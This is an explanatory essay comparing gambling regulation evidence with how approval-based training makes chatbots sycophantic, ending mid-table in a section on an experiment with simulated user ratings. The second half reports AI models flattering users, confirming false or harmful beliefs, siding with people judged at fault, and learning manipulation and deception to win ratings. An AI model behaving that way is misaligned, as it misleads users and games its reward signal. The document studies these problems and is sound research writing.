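Physical machines will follow more slowly. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that new machines in the main British categories will have time and loss limits, display the player's net position, and have no turbo or "slam-stop" features. Existing machines are exempt, so for some time customers may be able to choose between an old machine and a safer new one.

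From 9 April 2025, nobody could bet more than £5 a spin on an online slot, and from 21 May the limit for people aged 18 to 24 was £2. The government had consulted on limits between £2 and £15, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to consultation*.

Together with the minimum spin time, a stake limit caps how fast a player can lose money. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* describes the aim as a "theoretical cap on losses per given time period". At full speed, a player can now stake at most £7,200 an hour, or £2,880 if they are under 25. With a 10% house edge, average hourly losses would be £720 and £288. The cap is therefore too high to keep most people's losses affordable. It mainly rules out extreme stakes, such as the hundreds of thousands of spins above £100 that the commission counted in 2021.

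### Slots revenue kept rising

The most recent detailed figures come from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026), which covers about 70% of the online market. They compare January to March 2026, when both stake limits were in force, with the same months of 2025, just before the limits began. The per-account figures below are calculated from the report's monthly totals.

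| Online slots | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (players' losses) | £689 million | £773 million |
| Spins | 23.4 billion | 25.1 billion |
| Average monthly active accounts | 4.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Monthly revenue per active account | £50.57 | £53.59 |
| Monthly spins per active account | 1,717 | 1,739 |
| Sessions | 172 million | 202 million |
| Sessions over an hour | 10.1 million | 8.9 million |

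Revenue rose by 12% while the number of sessions over an hour fell by 12%, but the fall may not mean that people played less. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) warns that some operators had changed how they measure the length of a session. If a company starts counting a visit with a break in the middle as two sessions, it will record fewer long sessions even if its customers play as much as before.

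Figures that don't depend on the definition of a session show no such decline. The average active account made about 1% more spins a month than a year earlier and lost 6% more. Revenue per spin also rose, from 2.9p to 3.1p. The stake limits may still have protected the people who used to bet the most, since averages across millions of accounts could easily hide a large fall among a few thousand. Losses might also have grown faster without the limits.

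The commission has stopped publishing this dataset, so there are no later quarters to compare. Annual figures for the wider market also show growth. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino revenue, which includes slots, rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the financial year 2025/26.

Better evidence on the stake limits should come from the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which is evaluating them for the government and the commission. Sutcliffe (2026) wrote in *Evaluation update* in February that a report was planned by the end of the year, and a minister told Parliament in May that the findings would appear "later this year". The DCMS's *Gambling Act Review evaluation plan* lists regression discontinuity among the methods, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The stake limits create a cutoff at age 25, because players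 aged 24 can bet up to £2 and players aged 25 can bet up to £5. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in their losses would probably be due to the limit.

### Norway removed its slot machines

Norway went much further than Britain. It banned slot machines from accepting banknotes in July 2006, and a year later it removed the machines, which had stood in shops, kiosks and other everyday places. Around 2009, the state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, began to install a smaller number of replacements, which players could use only with a personal card. The card capped each player's total losses across every machine in the country, initially at 400 kroner a day and 2,200 kroner a month. The machines also made players take a break after an hour.

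Ingeborg Lund's *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers when EGMs are Banned* (2009) compared players of electronic gaming machines (EGMs) before and after Norway removed the machines. After the removal, people gambled less often and fewer had gambling problems. Lund found no sign that they had switched to other forms of gambling or that an illegal market in machines had emerged. Rossow and Hansen's *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway* (2016) reviews a longer period and also describes falls in gambling spending and problem gambling after the banknote ban and the removal.

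Unlike the British assessment, this research includes a measure of harm. The change was also abrupt and covered all of Norway, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation, although there was no control group that kept the old machines. The research cannot show which features of a machine matter, because the replacements differed from the old machines in number, games, payment method and loss limits all at once.

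The removal also came before most people had smartphones they could gamble on. Later surveys by the University of Bergen put problem gambling in Norway at 0.9% of the population in 2015, 1.4% in 2019 and 0.6% in 2022. The rate rose between 2015 and 2019 with the strict machines in place, so controlling one product evidently wasn't enough to keep problem gambling down permanently.

### Australia mostly made limits optional

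Australia has long debated the same idea. In its 2010 report, the Productivity Commission recommended capping bets at A$1 and creating a universal system that let players set binding limits before they started. The state of Victoria connected its machines to a statewide limit-setting system, YourPlay, in December 2015. But people in pubs and clubs could play without using it, and almost everybody did. A 2019 evaluation by the South Australian Centre for Economic Studies found that YourPlay accounted for a tiny fraction of the money staked there.

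In December 2023, Victoria made cards and limits compulsory at its only casino, Crown Melbourne. This was a weak test of compulsory limits because players chose their own, and anyone who reached theirs could go to a nearby pub with machines that didn't require a card.

Tasmania planned a system closer to Norway's, with default loss limits of A$100 a day, A$500 a month and A$5,000 a year. At the maximum bet and house edge, where losses average A$468 an hour, a player would typically reach the daily limit in about 13 minutes. The state government postponed the scheme in 2024, before it had produced any results, so there is more Australian evidence about the failure of optional limits than about the effects of compulsory ones.

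### Messages, voluntary limits and self-exclusion

Most gambling companies would rather inform their customers than restrict them. Messages are also easier to test than laws, because a website can show a message to some customers and not others.

*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two versions of a pop-up message that a gambling site showed to people who had played 1,000 slot games in a row. With a plain version, 0.67% of the sessions that reached this point ended when the message appeared. A more elaborate version, which told players how unusual it was to play that many games and addressed common mistaken beliefs about winning, roughly doubled the figure to 1.39%. Players still carried on in almost 99% of these sessions, and those who stopped might have come back later.

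Britain's on-screen display of time and losses had no visible effect on players' awareness. In the Gambling Commission's surveys, most players already said they knew how long they played and how much they spent, and this didn't change when the display was introduced. They may have been wrong, as Australian machine players were when researchers compared their memories with their records. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice*, reports that the commission later found that making information available doesn't necessarily leave players feeling informed.

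In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (2019), Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring randomly assigned 4,328 customers of an online gambling company to receive either a prompt to set a voluntary deposit limit or no prompt. More people set a limit when prompted, but the groups' losses didn't differ over the next three months. A limit can fail to reduce losses if people set it far above what they would have spent anyway, raise it when they reach it, or deposit money with another company.

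Since 30 September 2026, British operators have had to offer customers a gross deposit limit, which is stricter than a net limit. Wiggin explains that a gross limit caps the total a customer pays in, while a net limit subtracts withdrawals. For example, a customer with a £100 limit who deposits £100, wins and withdraws £80 could deposit another £80 under a net limit but would have to wait under a gross one. Customers can still choose how high to set the gross limit.

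Self-exclusion goes furthest, since people ask gambling companies to refuse their business altogether. Britain's national scheme, GamStop, covers every licensed gambling website for at least six months. People who sign up for such schemes often do better afterwards. Ladouceur, Sylvain and Gosselin (2007), in *Self-exclusion program*, followed 161 people who had banned themselves from casinos in Quebec, and their urge to gamble and their gambling problems both declined. But the study had no comparison group, and these people might have improved anyway, since people tend to exclude themselves at a bad moment and they had already decided to stop.

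Exclusion also works only where companies enforce it. *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?* (Håkansson and Henzel, 2020) reports a Swedish survey in which 38% of people who had used the national scheme said they had gambled while excluded. Many had used online casinos, presumably including unlicensed ones, which don't check the register.

Public awareness is another obstacle. The British campaign TalkBanStop combines GamStop with a helpline and software that blocks gambling sites on a person's devices. GamCare's *Talk Ban Stop Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that the scheme "is working, and can go further", and that more people now recognize it, though their understanding is still weak. GamCare is one of the charities behind the campaign, so its evaluation is not independent.

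### Which approach has the best evidence?

Changing the product ranks first, mainly because researchers found less problem gambling in Norway after a large, sudden removal of gambling machines. Britain's design rules are weaker support because they were milder and their effect on harm is unknown. However, players who had to spin more slowly did not raise their stakes to compensate, which had been a common worry. Changing the product might not rank first if it included only adjustments to speed or sound, and not removing machines.

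Compulsory caps on losses come second. A cap that players can't avoid necessarily limits their losses, whatever their psychology. A cap on individual bets is less reliable because players can place more bets, although the bet cap in the machine-speed experiment described earlier did reduce losses. We lack good evidence on whether caps reduce harm. Norway introduced its loss limits alongside other changes, Tasmania never put its limits into effect, and in Britain losses per account have grown since the stake limits began.

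Information and voluntary limits rank last. Researchers have tested them in some of the most rigorous studies and found small effects or none. A regulator that insists on a randomized trial before acting may therefore choose pop-up messages simply because they are easy to randomize. Self-exclusion is harder to rank. It probably helps many of the people who use it, but it reaches them only after they have recognized a problem and decided to act on it.

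### Do stricter rules spoil the game or drive players to illegal sites?

One of the gambling industry's two main objections to stricter rules is that they make games worse for the majority who play without trouble. In the commission's surveys, the share of slots players who said they enjoyed the games was 66% before the 2021 changes, 67% in December and 73% the following March. The survey covered anyone who had played in the past year, so people who quit because they disliked the changes would still have been eligible. Complaints made up 0.17% of calls to the commission's contact center over 12 months. Most were about losing autoplay, and some callers mentioned physical discomfort, presumably from having to press the button more often.

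According to Vixio's *UK Slot Design Limits Questionable, Says Panel* (2022), some British gambling stakeholders said that the rules had done little to limit harm but might have made the games more fun, contrary to their colleagues' fears.

The other objection is that restrictions push customers to illegal sites, which have no stake limits and ignore self-exclusion. An industry standards body made this case in sponsored content on a political news site, PoliticsHome's *Shock new study reveals 1.5m Brits stake up to £4.3bn*. Of the £4.3 billion, £2.7 billion was for online gambling. These figures are amounts staked, which are easy to confuse with the much smaller amounts lost. If illegal sites kept 5% of stakes, for example, £2.7 billion would bring them £135 million, compared with the £5.7 billion that licensed online casinos took in 2025/26. The illegal market may well be bigger than the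 industry's figure suggests.

To conclude that the rules created a large illegal market, we would need evidence that illegal gambling grows when rules tighten; the market's size alone is not enough. The commission found no evidence of such growth after the 2021 changes, and revenue from licensed slots rose after both the design rules and the stake limits. More recent estimates of visits to illegal sites, through February 2026, rise and fall without a clear trend, according to SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026).

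These estimates are uncertain because they rely on web traffic figures with margins of error, as Livesley (2026), who leads the commission's data team, points out in *Illegal gambling*. Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a visitor's location, has also risen sharply since the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025, so some British customers may no longer appear in the figures. A modest shift toward illegal sites could have gone unnoticed.

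A commission study of bank records, covered by *UKGC Study* (2026), found that 91% of people who made repeated payments to illegal sites also used licensed ones. It also found that 45% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual threshold for problem gambling. The industry is right that the people who use illegal sites are often those the rules are most meant to protect. But since nearly all of them also gamble with licensed companies, rules for those companies can still reach part of their gambling.

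## Why does training on approval favor agreement?

A developer who trains on approval can reinforce a feature without knowing why it works, much as a casino keeps whichever game earns the most. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, training can turn that preference into a strong tendency in the model to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common name for preference-based fine-tuning with a reward model.

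### From choices to scores

A reward model must turn a large number of choices between two answers into one score per answer. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))*

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. If A wins a share *p* of the comparisons, rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores:

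*r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think it can. One answer agrees, and another correctly says it can't. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, largely cancel out over many choices, but a bias that many raters share does not. Collecting questions from both sides of a debate doesn't remove a shared bias toward agreement, because raters who favor whichever side the user takes will still teach the reward model to score agreement highly. Other shared biases could enter the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions change what paid raters prefer, though they have not yet tested this.

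### From scores to behavior

When developers train the chat model on these scores, they also penalize it for moving too far from the starting model. If this training worked perfectly, the probability of each answer would become:

*new probability = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z*

Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores, so a heavier penalty means a smaller β.

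From this formula, Shapira and colleagues derive how much more common any given behavior becomes:

*change in frequency = Cov(behavior, exp(β × score)) / Z*

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two things tend to occur together. Here it is calculated across the answers that the starting model would give. Roughly speaking, training makes a behavior more common if it tends to appear in that model's higher-scoring answers, even if nobody asks for the behavior or notices it. The result also applies to behaviors other than agreement. If answers that end with an offer of more help tended to score higher, training would produce more of those offers too.

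In the muscle example, assume that all agreeing answers have the same score and that all corrections have a score 0.20 lower. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20 × β), which is about 7.4 when β is 10. The effect depends heavily on how often the starting model already agreed:

| Agreement with the false belief before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 10 |
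|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 30% | 34% | 76% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

If a model agrees 50% of the time before training, training with β = 1 raises that to 55%, exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. With β = 10, it rises to 88%. Training then turns the raters' slight preference into a strong one, even though the reward model captured their choices perfectly.

Small biases therefore matter most where the model is uncertain. A model that almost always corrects the muscle myth, whatever the user thinks, produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. Even so, an increase in agreeing answers from 1% to 7% could affect many people if millions ask similar questions. A model is probably less certain when someone asks whether their novel is good or their sister is being unreasonable, so a small bias could have a larger effect there.

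By the same arithmetic, if raters preferred the correction 55% of the time, training with β = 10 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 5%. Training on approval amplifies what raters like and has no built-in tendency toward flattery.

Average preferences can also be misleading, as Shapira and colleagues point out. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat the correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are fawning and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is lower than the correction's because the fawning answers score so badly. Very light training would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training, with β = 10, would raise agreement from 30% to about 96%, because it would nearly eliminate the fawning answers and make the tactful ones much more common. Training on ratings that penalize crude flattery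 may therefore produce a model that flatters more skillfully.

This describes an ideal case with unlimited ratings and perfect training. Real reward models learn from limited data and make errors of their own, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Do real reward models favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, all trained on human choices, using questions from standard tests of factual knowledge. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged a chat model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a chat model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to correct it. The reward models then scored the answers.

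Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and truthful corrections scored higher on the rest. The split was similar for all three reward models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Style may explain some of the gap in scores. A model told to support the user probably also writes more confidently or encouragingly, and the researchers did not control for tone or length.

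The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts behavior. A different chat model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less likely where it scored correction higher. This result was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model was used to sort the prompts and select the answers. It still shows that the gap holds for answers a chat model gives on its own, not only for answers written to order.

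Shapira and colleagues also compared a chat model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the later version was more sycophantic. This result fits the theory, but it comes from a single comparison between two public models.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The theory holds only if raters are biased toward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of whether they are. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the workers' choices.

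Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, although not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the muscle example reflects a realistic bias.

Sharma and colleagues also asked people to choose between a truthful correction and a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake. They tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably. When the researchers used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to select answers, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

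However, matching a user's views is not always a fault, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three public datasets. An AI grader rated how strongly each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In the table, the margin is how often the preferred answer validated the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it validated the user less.

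| Dataset | Who chose | Overall margin | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

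Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did the work at Meta, conclude that the overall preference is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally validating. This is good evidence against the claim that people reward a model for agreeing with anything they say.

It is weaker evidence that such data are harmless. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. A 59% preference is larger than the one in the muscle example. A reward model might also overgeneralize from warranted agreement and score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this risk but could not check it because they did not train a model on the data.

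The differences between datasets suggest that it matters who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues propose that a rater might favor agreement because it can seem kinder, or because the rater may share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own questions, as users do when they click thumbs-up, so they predict that training on such ratings will produce more sycophancy than training on independent raters' choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o update used thumbs ratings of this kind.

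Nobody has tested the prediction directly. The results for moral and interpersonal claims fit it, since Chatbot Arena's visitors write their own prompts and often preferred validation of such claims even when it was unwarranted. The overall margins do not fit it, because the crowd workers' margin was slightly larger. The datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these differences could explain the pattern.

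### What happens when the question is personal?

How people react to answers about muscle is a poor guide to how they react when they ask whether they treated a friend badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a person's actions or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it has both contradicted and flattered the user.

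The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

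Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them, chosen at random, got a chatbot that took their side, and the rest got one that did not.

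Participants whose chatbot took their side were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiments with imagined conflicts produced larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

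Across the experiments, people also rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to return to the same chatbot with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may not have realized that they were approving of flattery. A rater who made the same mistake would unknowingly pass a preference for flattery on to the reward model.

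The stated intention to return matters most for the comparison with slot machines because it bears on the link between approval and retention. Approval and stated intention to return moved in the same direction here, but participants were speaking right after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they did return. The researchers also didn't test whether sycophancy makes conversations longer, since everyone in the live chat had eight turns.

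The experiments also had no neutral condition. Participants received either affirmation or disapproval, so some of the difference in ratings could come from participants disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took supposedly neutral answers as mild approval. Each participant rated only one kind of answer, whereas a reward model learns from people who see two answers side by side. People might judge a flattering answer more harshly when they see it next to a more thoughtful one.

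Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in a letter to Science, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng objects that highly rated online comments and expert replies may be a poor standard for how people normally treat each other, since "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." A friend who hears about the same conflict might take your side too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic model could seem less empathetic and fewer people might want to use it.

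Cheng and colleagues reply that no single human standard can be right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a neutral opinion, and their results held when they used crowd workers instead of Reddit users. On empathy, they cite one of their experiments, in which a warm, friendly tone did not account for the effects of sycophancy. Developers may therefore be able to reduce flattery without making chatbots less warm, although Meng's prediction about adoption remains untested.

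Meng's objection affects estimates of how much more sycophantic the models are than people. It matters less for approval training, which depends on which answers people rate higher, not on how often a friend would have said the same thing.

### What do users approve of in real conversations?

Anthropic has records of what users of its chatbot approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or make personal decisions for them. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of raters.

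Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Typically, the user wanted a belief confirmed, the model confirmed it, and the user built on the answer. In some conversations, Claude told people they were right that intelligence agencies were following them. Milder cases were more common, particularly in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had moderate or severe potential for some kind of problem.

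To see what users thought of such exchanges, the researchers analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for beliefs, moral judgments and personal decisions. The pattern also held across subjects, so it does not simply reflect a difference between, for example, relationship advice and computer programming.

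The ratings fell well below average when users appeared to have acted on the model's moral judgments or decisions against their own values. In the larger set of conversations, for example, some people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, and later told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." The researchers often identified such cases by looking for expressions of regret, which makes the low ratings less surprising, since people who say they regret following advice will rate it badly.

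The ratings stayed above average even when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them never found out that it was false. This is a serious weakness in approval as a training signal, because it can register a mistake only if the user discovers it and returns to the conversation to report it. A person whose marriage suffers because of bad advice may not think to go back and rate the advice poorly.

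The ratings cannot show that people preferred these answers to better ones, since no one saw an alternative. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may not be typical. Someone who asks for a finished message and gets one has reason to be pleased, even if it makes them less independent.

The covariance formula suggests that training directly on these ratings would probably make disempowering answers more common. Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but they examined a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to choose among them.

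Choosing from more answers did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. In the formula's terms, disempowerment and reward barely varied together. This is fairly reassuring about the influence of raw thumbs ratings, because the reward model did not reproduce the preference visible in them. But it did not correct the problem either, so a starting model that tended to give disempowering answers would continue to do so. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader classified answers inconsistently enough that it could hide a small effect.

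### Users who dislike flattery

Some users notice flattery and resent it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They paraphrased all quotations to protect people's identities. One user complained that the model opened every answer by praising the question, and wanted it to "just answer the damn question directly." Another gave it deliberately bad business ideas and called it a "yes man" after it supported every one.

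People also compared versions of ChatGPT, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini to see whether a rival would be more critical. Some said they had stopped trusting the answers. If enough such users give a thumbs-down or move to another product, this will lower both approval and retention, and a company that watches either measure will have a reason to reduce flattery.

It is unclear how many people react this way, because the researchers searched for words related to flattery and so mostly found people with an opinion about it. The posts also don't show how many users switched to a rival. Others on the forum wanted affirmation, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma. The complaints also tend to concern obvious flattery, such as praise for an ordinary question. People who mistake flattery for objectivity, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did, have no reason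 to complain about it. Irritated users may therefore push models toward subtler agreement, much like the raters in the earlier example who rejected only the fawning answers.

### Agreement without human approval

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the model Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, it wrote that good answers "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

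The researchers then trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge that followed these instructions. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite value. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect. Another 20 values, picked at random, had mixed effects.

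A model can also become more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short description of the user just before a question, as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Even without a description, the rate varied from 0.2% for one model to 48% for another, so developers evidently have a lot of control over how agreeable a model is.

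A sycophantic answer is therefore weak evidence that a company trained on user approval. It could equally come from the instructions given to an AI judge, stored information about the user, or patterns learned in pretraining.

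## What happened when models were trained on user feedback?

To judge what approval training does in practice, we need to know what the developer rewarded. OpenAI disclosed this for one ChatGPT update in 2025, after the update went wrong. Some months earlier, researchers had tried a more extreme version of approval training on simulated users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea "has potential". Another user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model's reply began "That's incredibly powerful"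 (quoted in Lambert, *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF).

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, more detailed one, from May 2, it wrote that the update had combined several changes, including the reward signal from thumbs ratings, adjustments to memory and fresher data.

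OpenAI confirmed that it had added the thumbs signal, but was more tentative about its effect. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that thumbs ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company did not disclose what the primary signal was or how it weighted each signal.

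Adding a new signal can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing one is unchanged, because training uses their combined score. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary signal, the candid answer leads by 0.05, but at 70% of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.05. For a model that initially flatters people half the time, the earlier formula with β = 10 gives 38% flattering answers in the first case and 62% in the second.

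Lambert thinks the thumbs signal "overpowered" the other signals. His intuition is that reinforcement learning will improve whichever objective is easiest to move. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams concluded, more firmly than the company did in public, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

That may well be right, but neither OpenAI's explanations nor the reporting describes a comparison between two models that differed only in the thumbs signal. Memory is another possible explanation, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a short description of the user was enough to make most models more agreeable.

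### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good. So had the A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

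Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers created many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B tests. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and to keep the conversation going.

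In this case approval and retention rose together among real users, whereas the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had only said that they would return to a flattering chatbot. But the reporting doesn't give the size of the increase, and the candidates differed in more than flattery. Engineers had also been trying to improve science, coding and memory, so people may have come back because HH was more useful.

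A version can win an A/B test and still provoke such an outcry because the test compares averages. If most people mildly prefer a version and a few can't stand it, the average can still favor it, but the people who post screenshots are the few who dislike it.

### What OpenAI changed

The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI described its behavior as "more balanced", but chief executive Sam Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

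OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over bad behavior even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and offer users more control over the model's personality. It said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. The revision could reduce flattery that people come to regret. But if the company judges long-term satisfaction by whether people return, it will reward retention.

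GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. That October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found that it handled simulated mental health crises much better. GPT-5 was still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

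Those assessments are more than a year old and cover only mental health, which is one part of sycophancy. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the assessments are a poor guide to ChatGPT today. They do show that the company could reduce the problem, though it lost some approval by doing so. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

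### An experiment with simulated thumbs

OpenAI changed several things at once. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of user ratings by making them the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model. A second language model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chat model on both groups, and repeated the process with the updated model.

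The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from single answers marked good or bad, as thumbs ratings do. It doesn't need comparisons between answers.

The experiment covered four settings and used 128,000 opening prompts in total, written by another model. The table gives the simulated users' average ratings before and after training in each setting.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Rating before | Rating after |
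|---|---|---|---|
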